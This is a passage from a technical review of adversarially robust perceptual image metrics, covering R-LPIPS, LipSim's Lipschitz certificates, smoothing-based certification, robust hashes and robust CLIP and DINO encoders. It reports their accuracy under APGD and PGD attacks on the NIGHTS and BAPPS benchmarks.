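Several other differences made the retest harder. APGD sets its own step sizes, so it is less likely to stall than the PGD attack used in 2023. Croce and colleagues also attacked the reference image, which changes both distances at once. If the candidates are 0.20 and 0.30 from the reference, an attack on the nearer candidate has to raise its distance by 0.10 to produce a tie, while an attack on the reference can produce one by raising the smaller distance by 0.05 and lowering the larger by 0.05. Attacking the reference is realistic for copy search, where an attacker alters one picture before a system compares it with many others.

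The team enlarged the BAPPS patches from 64×64 to 224×224 pixels before attacking them. This gives the attacker 150,528 values to change instead of 12,288, about 12 times as many, so a limit of 4/255 on the enlarged images could be more harmful than 8/255 on the originals. The ℓ2 budget of 3, spread evenly over the enlarged image, changes each value by about 2 gray levels, slightly less than the 2.3 allowed by a budget of 1.0 on the original patches.

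A mismatch between training and testing is a less likely explanation. In the 2023 paper, training perturbs a distorted patch, but Croce and colleagues describe the model they downloaded as trained against attacks on the reference. If so, training and the retest both attacked the reference, which should have favored R-LPIPS.

R-LPIPS does have some robustness. Under the same ℓ∞ attack, DreamSim and the ordinary CLIP and DINO encoders kept 0.1% or less on BAPPS and at most 3.6% on NIGHTS. Croce and colleagues did not include standard LPIPS, so their results don't show how much of R-LPIPS's robustness comes from adversarial training rather than from AlexNet itself. Their own metrics, which use adversarially trained encoders, kept between 19% and 30% on BAPPS.

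R-LPIPS does worst on the distortion types where the candidate images are most alike. It keeps 20.8% on CNN-based distortions, but 1.2% on frame interpolation and 0.2% on deblurring, where the candidates are outputs of competing programs and often look similar. Ghildyal and Liu found the same pattern in other metrics.

Reweighting also can't supply information that the features lack. On THINGS, a dataset where the task is to pick the odd one out among three pictures of objects, R-LPIPS scored 38.3% without any attack. Guessing would score 33.3%, and an ordinary CLIP encoder scored 50.7%.

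### R-LPIPS in 2026

Recent papers on adversarial attacks tend to cite R-LPIPS as a warning and then measure with LPIPS. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions R-LPIPS among its reasons for not relying on a single metric, then reports nine measures of how visible or natural the attacked images are, including LPIPS and DISTS but not R-LPIPS. At a budget of 16/255, its method lowers LPIPS by an average of 17%. The method doesn't optimize against LPIPS, so the comparison may well be fair, but a more robust distance would have been a useful check.

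*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* compares attacked images with the originals using seven measures, but R-LPIPS is again not among them. One of its settings makes the attack stronger and raises LPIPS by 0.019 to 0.060, depending on the strength. These increases are smaller than the 0.074 that a two-pixel crop produced in the vision-language study, though the two studies used different images.

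Other papers limit what they conclude from the numbers. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) tests attacks that normally make large changes to a few pixel values. Capping each change at 4/255 lowered one attack's success rate from 89.4% to 85.5% and its median LPIPS distance from 0.0155 to 0.0049. The paper states explicitly that such differences do not establish what people can see.

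R-LPIPS keeps ordinary features and learns robust weights, while some recent work uses robust features with fixed weights. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) uses such a distance to find the smallest meaningful change to a picture that would alter a classifier's decision. With an ordinary distance, the search tends to return an adversarial perturbation, which explains nothing to a person. The paper's distance uses features from several layers of a robust network and weights each layer by one divided by its number of values. It has no learned channel weights, so any robustness has to come from the features.

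## LipSim: a distance with a proven bound

The evidence that E-LPIPS and R-LPIPS are robust comes from attacks that did limited damage, so a better attack can overturn it, as the 2025 retest did for R-LPIPS. In 2024 Ghazanfari and colleagues, who also developed R-LPIPS, published LipSim (Lipschitz Similarity Metric) with a proof that a perturbation of a given size can change a LipSim distance only by a limited amount, no matter how the attacker found it. The bound comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images, and the guarantees are useful only for very small changes.

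### How far an embedding can move

A function is 1-Lipschitz if its output never moves further than its input. For an encoder *f* and a perturbation δ, this means

$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2\le\|\delta\|_2.$$

If the pixels change by an ℓ2 length of 0.2, the embedding moves by at most 0.2.

Most networks have a limit of this kind, but it is usually far too high to be useful. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that the limits of successive layers multiply. Ten layers that can each double a change could multiply it by 1,024. The real figure is usually much lower, but checking exactly whether an ordinary network's output stays the same around an image is NP-complete, so it takes too long for large networks. If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, the product is 1, however many layers there are.

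The bound on the distance follows in a few lines. LipSim gives every embedding length 1, so the cosine distance is *d*(*a*, *b*) = 1 − *f*(*a*)·*f*(*b*). If an attacker adds δ to *a* and leaves *b* alone, then

$$|d(a+\delta,b)-d(a,b)|=|(f(a+\delta)-f(a))\cdot f(b)|\le\|f(a+\delta)-f(a)\|_2\,\|f(b)\|_2\le\|\delta\|_2.$$

The first inequality holds because a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths. The second holds because *f*(*b*) has length 1 and *f* is 1-Lipschitz. A distance of 0.6 therefore stays between 0.4 and 0.8 under a perturbation of length 0.2.

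The limit is tighter for an image and its own altered copy. The cosine distance between two unit vectors is half the square of the straight-line distance between them, so

$$d(x,x+\delta)\le\tfrac{1}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2.$$

For a perturbation of length 0.2, the distance is at most 0.02.

The bound keeps nearly identical images close together, which is the second of Kettunen and colleagues' two conditions, but only training can push different-looking images apart. An encoder that gave every image the same embedding would also be 1-Lipschitz, but it would make a poor metric because all its distances would be zero.

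### The certified radius of a judgment

In a 2AFC triplet, the margin *M* is the gap between the two distances from the reference *x*. Writing *n* for the nearer candidate and *m* for the farther one,

$$M=d(x,m)-d(x,n)=f(x)\cdot\big(f(n)-f(m)\big).$$

By the same argument as before, a perturbation of the reference changes *M* by at most ‖δ‖₂ times the distance between the candidates' embeddings. The ranking therefore cannot reverse within the certified radius

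$$R=\frac{M}{\|f(n)-f(m)\|_2}.$$

Suppose the distances are 0.30 and 0.40, a margin of 0.1, and the candidates' embeddings are 0.4 apart. The radius is then 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. A perturbation of that length can change the margin by at most 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, just enough for a tie.

A standard formula for Lipschitz classifiers would divide the margin by 2 and give a radius of only 0.05. It allows for one distance rising by the full length of the perturbation while the other falls as much. This can't happen when the candidates have similar embeddings, because moving the reference then changes both distances in nearly the same way.

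The radius applies only to changes in the reference. If the attacker alters a candidate instead, its distance can change by up to ‖δ‖₂, so the guaranteed radius in this example falls to the margin, 0.1. The formula never gives a radius above 1, because *f*(*x*) has length 1 and so *M* can't exceed the distance between the candidates' embeddings.

### Building the encoder

LipSim's encoder has 20 convolutional and 7 linear layers of a type called SLL (SDP-based Lipschitz layer). Apart from an extra scaling factor, each layer computes

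$$\phi(x)=x-2W D^{-1}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}x+b).$$

Training determines *W* and *b*, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. *D* is diagonal, and each diagonal entry is the sum of the absolute values in one row of *W*ᵀ*W*, so larger weights produce a larger divisor.

For example, with single numbers, if *W* = 3 and *b* = 0, then *D* = 9. An input of 1 gives 1 − 2 × 3 × 3 / 9 = −1, and an input of 2 gives 2 − 2 × 3 × 6 / 9 = −2. The inputs and the outputs are both 1 apart. *W* = 300 would give the same results, so the bound holds whatever weights training produces.

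Scaling short embeddings to length 1 can move them further apart. For example, (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) are only 0.14 apart, but scaling them gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 1.41 apart. This never happens to vectors that already have length 1 or more, so LipSim adds a constant vector to make the embeddings longer, then shortens them to length 1. If an embedding is still too short after the constant is added, LipSim gives no judgment, but this never happened on NIGHTS.

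DreamSim's encoders are not 1-Lipschitz, so Ghazanfari and colleagues trained a new encoder to reproduce DreamSim's embedding of each ImageNet photograph, a method called distillation. They also trained it to give the same embedding to a copy of the photograph with randomly altered brightness, contrast, hue and saturation, which discourages it from relying too much on color.

The last step is fine-tuning on NIGHTS with the same type of loss as DreamSim, but with a target margin of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.5 instead of 0.05. If the preferred image is closer by 0.1, DreamSim's loss is zero. With a target of 0.5, the loss is still 0.4, so training keeps widening the gap, which usually increases the certified radius.

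### Accuracy under attack

Ghazanfari and colleagues attacked the reference images in NIGHTS with APGD. The table shows how often each metric still agreed with human judgments at ℓ2 budgets from 0.5 to 3.0, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINO are single encoders tuned on NIGHTS.

| ℓ2 budget | LipSim | DreamSim | DINO | OpenCLIP | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.58 | 96.16 | 94.52 | 95.45 | 93.91 |
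| 0.5 | 82.89 | 46.27 | 81.91 | 72.31 | 29.93 |
| 1.0 | 79.82 | 16.66 | 59.04 | 42.32 | 8.44 |
| 2.0 | 72.20 | 0.93 | 19.29 | 11.84 | 1.20 |
| 3.0 | 61.84 | 0.93 | 6.35 | 3.28 | 0.27 |

*Accuracy in %, from Ghazanfari and colleagues. The clean score identifies the LipSim version as the one distilled from DreamSim and tuned with a margin of 0.2.*

A budget of 0.5 would change each value by a third of a gray level if spread evenly over a 224×224 color image. An attack of that size lowers DreamSim's accuracy from 96.16% to 46.27%, slightly below chance. At 2.0, or about 1.3 gray levels per value, nearly all its judgments are wrong. DreamSim combines three encoders, but two of them, DINO and OpenCLIP, are each more robust alone. Perhaps the attack works mainly through CLIP, the weakest of the three.

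LipSim starts more than 10 points lower but loses only 2.7 points at 0.5 and 13.4 at 2.0.

In a second test, the team used PGD to move the embeddings of 500 ImageNet photographs as far as possible with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0. The average DreamSim distance between a photograph and its altered copy reached about 0.6. LipSim's distances stayed close to zero, well below the proven limit of 0.5.

LipSim does worse against ℓ∞ attacks. Under APGD, it scored 62.28% when each value could change by up to 0.01, or 2.6 gray levels, and 15.19% when the limit was 0.03. DreamSim scored 2.24% at 0.01. These limits allow much larger perturbations than the budgets in the table, with ℓ2 lengths of up to 3.9 at 0.01 and 11.6 at 0.03.

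These scores depend heavily on the attack. At the same ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, PGD left LipSim at 75.27%, five times its accuracy under APGD. With an ℓ2 budget of 2.0, a momentum-based attack left DreamSim at 52.69%, whereas APGD left it at 0.93%. LipSim's 72.20% is therefore only the share of triplets on which APGD failed, and another attack might succeed on some of them.

### Accuracy with a proof

The certified score is the share of triplets that LipSim classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. No attack of that size or smaller can push accuracy below this score. The table covers the versions distilled from DreamSim.

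| Score | Trained with margin 0.2 | Trained with margin 0.4 | Trained with margin 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.58 | 83.33 | 82.89 |
| Certified at 36/255 | 62.88 | 65.40 | 66.39 |
| Certified at 72/255 | 35.36 | 43.69 | 44.90 |
| Certified at 108/255 | 11.18 | 21.11 | 23.46 |

*NIGHTS scores in %, from Ghazanfari and colleagues; budgets are ℓ2 lengths for pixel values from 0 to 1.*

Raising the margin from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers clean accuracy by 2.7 points. It raises the certified score by 3.5 points at a perturbation budget of 36/255 and by 12.3 points at 108/255, so the larger margin helps most at larger budgets.

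With a margin of 0.5, the version distilled from OpenCLIP has a clean score of 81.30% and slightly higher certified scores than the version distilled from DreamSim at budgets of 72/255 (45.12%) and 108/255 (25.38%). Ghazanfari and colleagues nonetheless say the DreamSim version has the best certified scores.

The certified budgets are tiny. An ℓ2 length of 36/255, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224×224 color image, averages 0.09 gray levels per value. Stored images normally use whole gray levels, so an attacker with this budget could change at most 36² = 1,296 values by one level each, less than 1% of the total. At 108/255, the limit is 11,664 values, or about 8%. Saving a photograph as an ordinary JPEG usually changes it far more than either budget allows, so the certificate does not cover such a copy.

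LipSim's certified score is far below its measured accuracy under attack. For the version with a margin of 0.2, the certified score at 108/255 (0.42) is 11.18%, but accuracy under APGD was still 82.89% at the slightly larger budget of 0.5. Accuracy under the worst possible attack at 0.42 could be anywhere between 11.18% and the clean score of 85.58%. It is probably much closer to the clean score, because the certificate assumes that the embedding moves as far as the perturbation allows and in the most damaging direction. Brau and colleagues note that a certificate underestimates the smallest change needed to reverse a decision wherever the network's output changes less than its bound permits.

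Brau and colleagues also stress that a certificate proves that a judgment is stable, not that it is correct. If LipSim confidently picks the wrong candidate, the formula will still certify that choice. The certified scores avoid this problem by counting only correct judgments, but someone using LipSim on new images has no human votes to check against.

LipSim's guarantees are weaker on BAPPS, which was not used to fine-tune it. The version with a margin of 0.5 agrees with people on 74.29% of BAPPS triplets when the votes for each triplet are rounded to a single answer, but its certified score at 36/255 is 31.20%.

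Keeping every layer 1-Lipschitz also seems to limit what the encoder can learn. In a test on ten ImageNet classes, Ghazanfari and colleagues classified each image by its ten nearest neighbors. This was correct 99.03% of the time with DreamSim's embeddings and 85.32% with LipSim's.

### The 2025 retest

Croce and colleagues ran the same attacks on three versions of LipSim as on R-LPIPS. The table gives the NIGHTS results.

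| Metric | No attack | ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ2 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| LipSim, before fine-tuning | 86.6 | 8.6 | 26.5 |
| LipSim, margin 0.2 | 88.5 | 23.1 | 46.6 |
| LipSim, margin 0.5 | 85.1 | 32.8 | 53.1 |

*Accuracy in %, from Croce and colleagues.*

All three versions of LipSim satisfy the same Lipschitz bound, but their robustness differs widely. Fine-tuning with a margin of 0.5 nearly quadruples accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack and doubles it under the ℓ2 attack. Robustness therefore depends both on limiting how far the embedding can move and on keeping the distances in a triplet far enough apart that this movement doesn't reverse their order.

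The version with a margin of 0.2 scores 46.6% at an ℓ2 budget of 3, compared with 61.84% in the original test. The attack may have been stronger, but that can't be the only difference, since the clean scores don't match either (88.5% against 85.58%). The two teams may have used different trained weights or prepared the images differently. Neither result conflicts with the proof, because a budget of 3 is far beyond the largest radius the formula can give.

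With a margin of 0.5, LipSim is about twice as robust as R-LPIPS on NIGHTS. On BAPPS, which R-LPIPS was trained on, LipSim's two fine-tuned versions keep only 6% to 7% under the ℓ∞ attack and 12% to 15% under the ℓ2 attack, about as much as R-LPIPS.

### Certifying with random noise

Randomized smoothing provides guarantees for an existing network without rebuilding it. It runs the network on many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and combines the outputs. A small change to the input only slightly alters how likely each noisy copy is, so the combined output can't change abruptly. Researchers first used it for classifiers, where the combined output is the class with the most votes. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) extended it to outputs such as images and bounding boxes, where voting doesn't work because the outputs may all differ.

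Center smoothing runs the network on 10,000 noisy copies of the input by default and returns the output with the smallest median distance to the others. It then runs the network on another million copies to find a radius *R* around this output that contains enough of the results. If the input changes within the budget, the returned output moves by at most 3*R*. This guarantee holds with 99% probability. Each input took one to three minutes on a single graphics card, even though some of the experiments used far fewer copies. LipSim's certificate is deterministic and needs only the embeddings of the three images.

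The 3*R* bound relies on the triangle inequality, under which the direct distance from *a* to *c* is never more than the distance through *b*. LPIPS can violate this rule because it squares differences. For the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distances of the two steps add up to 2, but the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4. Squared distances do satisfy a weaker rule, in which the direct distance is at most twice the sum of the two steps. This rule loosens the bound from 3*R* to 10*R*, or from 0.15 to 0.5 when *R* is 0.05.

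Taking the square root of the distance restores the triangle inequality but hardly helps. The root is bounded by 3√*R*, so the distance itself is bounded by 9*R*.

Kumar and Goldstein's experiment with LPIPS also differs from LipSim in what it certifies. They changed the 128 input numbers of BigGAN, an image generator, by an ℓ2 length of at most 0.05 and bounded how different the generated pictures could become, as measured by LPIPS. This certifies the generator but doesn't protect LPIPS against someone who alters a picture's pixels.

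### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

LipSim still appears to be the only perceptual distance with certified scores on human similarity judgments. Newer work certifies two related kinds of image representation, general-purpose embeddings and perceptual hashes (short codes meant to be similar for images that look alike).

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, average an encoder's embeddings over noisy copies of the image. Their guarantee depends on how well the embedding survives noise. If *c* is the average cosine similarity between the noisy embeddings and the original one, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, then under any ℓ2 attack of size ε the similarity to the original embedding stays at or above

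$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac{1+c}{2}\right)-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)-1,$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *c* = 0.9, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645. Subtracting 0.5 leaves 1.145, and the guaranteed similarity is 0.75, which corresponds to a cosine distance of at most 0.25.

Ordinary encoders perform poorly with so much noise. For CLIP with σ = 0.5, the average radius within which the similarity is certified to stay above 0.5 is 0.101. Xia and colleagues raised this radius to 0.455 without changing CLIP, by adding a small network that removes noise from the image and another that corrects the embedding. The certificates use 10,000 noisy copies per image.

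LipSim's formula guarantees a similarity of at least 0.5 for perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 1, but this does not necessarily make it the stronger metric. Unrelated images may have a higher similarity under LipSim than under CLIP, in which case a score of 0.5 would be weaker evidence that two images are alike. Xia and colleagues tested classification and matching images with captions, so there are no 2AFC scores for comparing the two metrics.

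*CertPHash* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds the guarantee into the training of a perceptual hash. It tracks the range of values that each part of the network can take when the pixels vary within a set limit. For example, if *a* and *b* both lie between 0.4 and 0.6, then 2*a* − *b* must lie between 0.2 and 0.8. Training narrows the resulting range of hashes for each image and keeps the ranges of different images apart.

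For changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, Yang and colleagues certify 100% of cases against attacks that stop an altered image from matching its original, and 95% against attacks that make different images match. With ordinary adversarial training, the figures were 0.01% and 0%. Attacks could still fail on many of the uncertified images, because the calculated ranges can be much wider than the changes an attacker can cause.

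*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead applies random smoothing to existing hashes. Its system, DualShield, adds noise to both images many times and takes a majority vote on whether they match. If it can establish that a share *p* of the noisy comparisons match, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(*p*). With σ = 0.1 and *p* = 97.7%, the radius is 0.2. DualShield also makes small changes to each original before publication so that later copies match it more reliably, which raised the average radius from 0.252 to 0.299. Seven of the eight hashes have the same average radius, 0.2993, presumably the largest value that the number of noisy comparisons allows.

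Sun and colleagues also tested two CertPHash models on pairs of unrelated images. One wrongly matched 5.9% of the pairs and the other matched 100%. The second model's certificates are useless in that setup, because a system that matches everything never misses a copy. Yang and colleagues' own 95% figure suggests that their models can distinguish images under other settings, so the match threshold or the choice of images may explain the false matches.

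## Distances built on robust CLIP and DINO encoders

R-LPIPS reweights AlexNet's features without changing them, and LipSim gives up accuracy by using an encoder simple enough that its sensitivity to input changes can be bounded. Croce and colleagues started with CLIP and DINO, large encoders that already agree well with people. They retrained each encoder on adversarial images, without human similarity judgments, and used the cosine distance between its embeddings. On NIGHTS, the new distances keep most of their accuracy under attacks that make DreamSim wrong almost every time. Without an attack, they also agree with people more often than the original encoders do, which is unusual for adversarial training.

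### Two training losses

Both training methods start from a finished encoder and briefly apply adversarial training on ImageNet. TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), from 2023, uses the class labels. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing its embedding with those of captions such as "A photo of a lion", one for each class, and choosing the most similar. TeCoA attacks this choice:

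$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\,\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\,\psi(t_k))}}$$

Here φ is the image encoder, ψ the text encoder, *t*ₖ the caption for class *k*, and *y* the correct class. PGD searches for the image perturbation that makes the correct caption match the image as poorly as possible relative to the other captions. The optimizer then updates φ to reduce the resulting loss and keeps ψ fixed.

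Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, proposed FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings), which needs neither labels nor captions. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder and compares embeddings directly:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2^2$$

PGD alters the picture, within a fixed budget, to move its embedding as far as possible from the original encoder's embedding of the unaltered picture, and training reduces that distance. The budget also allows no change at all, so if the loss reached zero, unaltered pictures would keep exactly their original embeddings.

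Suppose the original embedding is (3, 4) and the new encoder gives (6, 8). Both vectors point the same way, so every cosine and the TeCoA loss stay the same, while the FARE loss is 3² + 4² = 25. Schlarmann and colleagues object that TeCoA lets the embedding's length drift like this, which can harm systems that use CLIP's unscaled output. This doesn't affect perceptual distances that use cosine, which ignores length. They also object that TeCoA protects only the distinctions between ImageNet's classes and may distort the embeddings of other subjects, which could matter for a perceptual distance.

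The difference is clear in LLaVA, a vision-language model that uses CLIP as its image encoder. Its average score on four captioning and question-answering tasks is 76.2 with the original CLIP, 65.0 with a FARE encoder and 55.2 with a TeCoA encoder. Under attacks of up to 4/255, the scores fall to 1.0, 26.3 and 24.0, respectively.

Schlarmann and colleagues used ten PGD steps per batch and went through ImageNet twice, which took about 0.2% of CLIP's original training compute. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) notes that TeCoA first appeared with a weaker recipe of two PGD steps and a budget of 1/255. Croce and colleagues used the newer recipe for both methods, with a budget of 4/255. They also applied FARE to DINO, which has no text encoder and so can't use TeCoA. The robust DINO is available on Hugging Face.

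### Accuracy on NIGHTS

The tests are the same 100-step APGD attacks on the reference image that Croce and colleagues ran on R-LPIPS and LipSim, with a budget of 4/255 (ℓ∞) or 3 (ℓ2) for pixel values from 0 to 1. If *s*(chosen) is the reference's cosine similarity to the image people chose and *s*(other) its similarity to the other image, the attack raises

$$\log\!\big(1+e^{-(s_{\text{chosen}}-s_{\text{other}})}\big).$$

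The attack optimizes this quantity, which depends only on the gap between the two similarities. The ranking reverses when the gap falls below zero.

The table shows encoders that were not tuned on human judgments. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches and processes them together. The number after the slash in a ViT's name is the patch width in pixels.

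| Encoder | Version | No attack | ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ2 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ConvNeXt-B | Original | 87.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | FARE | 90.6 | 74.3 | 66.1 |
| | TeCoA | 92.3 | 81.9 | 78.5 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | Original | 85.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| | FARE | 91.1 | 71.8 | 70.6 |
| | TeCoA | 91.0 | 79.1 | 79.7 |
| DINO, ViT-B/16 | Original | 90.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| | FARE | 90.9 | 72.2 | 73.2 |

*NIGHTS accuracy in %, from Croce and colleagues.*

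LipSim's best version kept 32.8% accuracy under the same ℓ∞ attack. The TeCoA ConvNeXt's accuracy is about two and a half times as high under that attack and 7.2 points higher without one. The ℓ2 results are encouraging because all these encoders were trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. An ℓ2 budget of 3 lets an attacker change 900 values by about 26 gray levels each, far more than the 4 levels used in training.

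TeCoA is more robust than FARE in every comparison. This makes sense if a perceptual distance needs only the direction of the embedding, because FARE also has to preserve the original embedding's length and every other detail. A larger encoder doesn't help. CLIP with ViT-L/14 scores 81.7% without an attack, and its TeCoA version reaches 89.1%, which is lower than all the smaller TeCoA encoders.

Croce and colleagues then tuned the encoders on NIGHTS with DreamSim's method, using only unaltered images.

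| Distance, tuned on NIGHTS | No attack | ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ2 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim (three encoders) | 96.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| CLIP, ConvNeXt-B | 95.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CLIP, ConvNeXt-B, FARE | 95.3 | 85.6 | 81.6 |
| CLIP, ConvNeXt-B, TeCoA | 95.0 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| DINO, ViT-B/16, FARE | 95.0 | 78.2 | 79.2 |

*NIGHTS accuracy in %, from Croce and colleagues.*

A single robust encoder scores within about a point of DreamSim without an attack and still judges most triplets correctly under attack. Tuning also makes the robust encoders more robust, although it uses no adversarial images. It raises the FARE ConvNeXt's accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack by 11.3 points. Croce and colleagues suggest that tuning makes the distance depend mainly on a few features that matter for NIGHTS, most of which are already robust. Tuning probably also helps by widening the gap between the two candidates' distances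 to the reference, since DreamSim's loss encourages a wider gap and LipSim gained robustness from larger margins. The original CLIP stays at 0.0% under attack even after tuning.

Tuning on NIGHTS hurts performance outside it. On the THINGS odd-one-out task, the FARE ConvNeXt scores 51.2% and DreamSim 47.5%. *Towards Unified Benchmark and Models for Multi-Modal Perceptual Metrics* (2024) found more generally that models tuned for one perceptual task often do poorly on others.

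### Why BAPPS remains difficult

The tuned FARE ConvNeXt has the best average robust accuracy on BAPPS under the ℓ∞ attack, at only 30.2%. It keeps about 90% of its clean accuracy on NIGHTS but only 40% on BAPPS. The table breaks down results for untuned ConvNeXt encoders.

| BAPPS distortion | Original CLIP, no attack | TeCoA, no attack | TeCoA, ℓ∞ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 78.5 | 78.6 | 42.8 |
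| CNN-based | 82.3 | 86.6 | 45.2 |
| Super-resolution | 67.3 | 75.8 | 26.7 |
| Deblurring | 55.3 | 64.9 | 13.6 |
| Colorization | 60.0 | 71.4 | 21.3 |
| Frame interpolation | 65.9 | 67.5 | 11.3 |
| Average | 68.2 | 74.1 | 26.8 |

*Accuracy in %, from Croce and colleagues.*

This is partly because NIGHTS leaves out triplets on which people disagreed. As with R-LPIPS, robust accuracy is lowest on frame interpolation and deblurring, where the two candidates are often nearly alike.

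Adversarial training may also be a disadvantage here. It teaches the encoder to give almost the same embedding to images that differ by at most 4 gray levels per value. Two deblurred versions of a patch may differ by little more than that in most places, so an encoder that is insensitive to the attack will also tend to miss some of the difference it is meant to measure. By contrast, NIGHTS triplets differ in pose, layout or number of objects, which a change of 4 gray levels cannot produce.

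Croce and colleagues write that their robust encoders beat the earlier robust metrics on BAPPS, which is true for the ℓ∞ attack but not always for the ℓ2 attack. Under the ℓ2 attack, the FARE ConvNeXt keeps 6.0% accuracy, less than R-LPIPS (12.3%) and LipSim trained with a margin of 0.5 (15.1%). The TeCoA ConvNeXt is barely ahead of them at 15.8%, while the TeCoA ViT-B/32 reaches 27.0%. ConvNeXt, the architecture that works best on NIGHTS, is therefore a poor choice if ℓ2 attacks on small distortions are the main concern.

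### Why does agreement with people rise?

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on ordinary images, and these encoders do get worse at classification. On ImageNet, the accuracy of CLIP's ConvNeXt falls from 71.8% to 67.1% with TeCoA and 62.6% with FARE. Its average over 13 other datasets falls from 71.6% to 56.2% with TeCoA and 60.2% with FARE. Yet all four CLIP encoders in the study gain 3 to 8 points on NIGHTS, and all four also improve on BAPPS.

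The fact that both methods trained on ImageNet probably doesn't explain the gain. Some NIGHTS images show ImageNet categories, but the gain is just as large on the rest. With TeCoA, the ConvNeXt's accuracy rises from 86.1% to 91.4% on images from other categories and from 88.0% to 92.9% on those from ImageNet categories.

Extra training on photographs alone can't explain FARE's gain either. The new encoder begins as a copy of the original, so without perturbations its loss would be zero from the start. The perturbations must therefore be responsible, though random noise might have had some of the same effect. The gain also means that FARE doesn't fully achieve its aim of preserving the original embeddings of unaltered images. If it had done so for the NIGHTS images, the score would have stayed at 87.2%. For TeCoA, the labels could account for part of the improvement, and training a version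 on the same labels without attacks would help to separate their effect from that of the attacks.

Croce and colleagues hypothesize that adversarial training suppresses features that a tiny change to the image can flip and strengthens those connected with what the image shows. In support, they cite earlier findings that robust classifiers have interpretable gradients, can generate recognizable images, and, like people, rely more on an object's shape than on its texture. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) add evidence on gradients by scoring 38 models on how closely each model's gradient pattern follows the structure of the input image. On average, this score ranked about 84% of model pairs in the same order as testing the models with attacks did.

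Another result from Croce and colleagues fits the hypothesis. They froze each ConvNeXt encoder and used NIGHTS to train only a small network on top of it. The network reached 94.5% with the TeCoA encoder and 90.2% with the original CLIP encoder. The robust embedding evidently makes the relevant information easier to use, rather than just happening to weight it better.

Adversarial training might also improve the distance partly by making the encoder a less specialized classifier, as the drop in classification accuracy suggests. Kumar, Houlsby and Kalchbrenner (2022), in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, found that among modern networks, better classifiers tend to match human similarity judgments less well. Some networks trained on ImageNet for fewer than five epochs matched people as well as the best networks trained directly on human judgments. Ignoring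 differences within a class, such as pose or color, helps a classifier, but people use these differences when they judge similarity. This explanation doesn't fully fit the results, because with ConvNeXt, TeCoA keeps more ImageNet accuracy than FARE and still gains more on NIGHTS.

The BAPPS results don't clearly favor either explanation. The TeCoA ConvNeXt gains 11.4 points on colorization and 9.6 on deblurring but only 0.1 on traditional distortions. An encoder that no longer reacts to faint artifacts could judge deblurred images more accurately. This would less obviously help with colorization, where the errors are often broad areas of the wrong color.

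Robust encoders are not more like human vision in every respect. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained ImageNet models with recordings from two areas of the macaque visual cortex and found that they matched the recordings no better than ordinary models did. The robust models did closely resemble one another, so adversarial training seems to have changed them in similar ways.

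In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two categories. Each of the four classifiers agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched a person's own choice at least 85% of the time.

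The figures near 50% look worse than they are because the two classifiers always gave opposite answers. Exactly one of them matched each person's choice, so their average agreement had to be 50%. Seventeen other robust classifiers, not used to make the pictures, give a fairer comparison. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. That gap is still substantial, though the pictures were chosen to be difficult. These results limit the general claim about human vision, but they don't contradict the gains on NIGHTS and BAPPS, because judging which of two pictures is closer to a third is a different task from naming a category.

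### Checking that the attack works

High robust accuracy can mean that the metric is robust or that the attack failed, as attacks at first did against several of the random defenses discussed earlier. When an attack fails because the gradients are unhelpful, the problem is called gradient masking. Croce and colleagues ran three checks for it on NIGHTS.

They first raised the perturbation budget. With a large enough budget, an attacker can turn the reference into a completely different picture, so accuracy should fall to zero. If it levels off above zero, the attack's optimizer is stuck. The TeCoA ConvNeXt's accuracy did reach zero under both kinds of attack.

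They also ran the attack on the FARE ConvNeXt for longer:

| APGD steps | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
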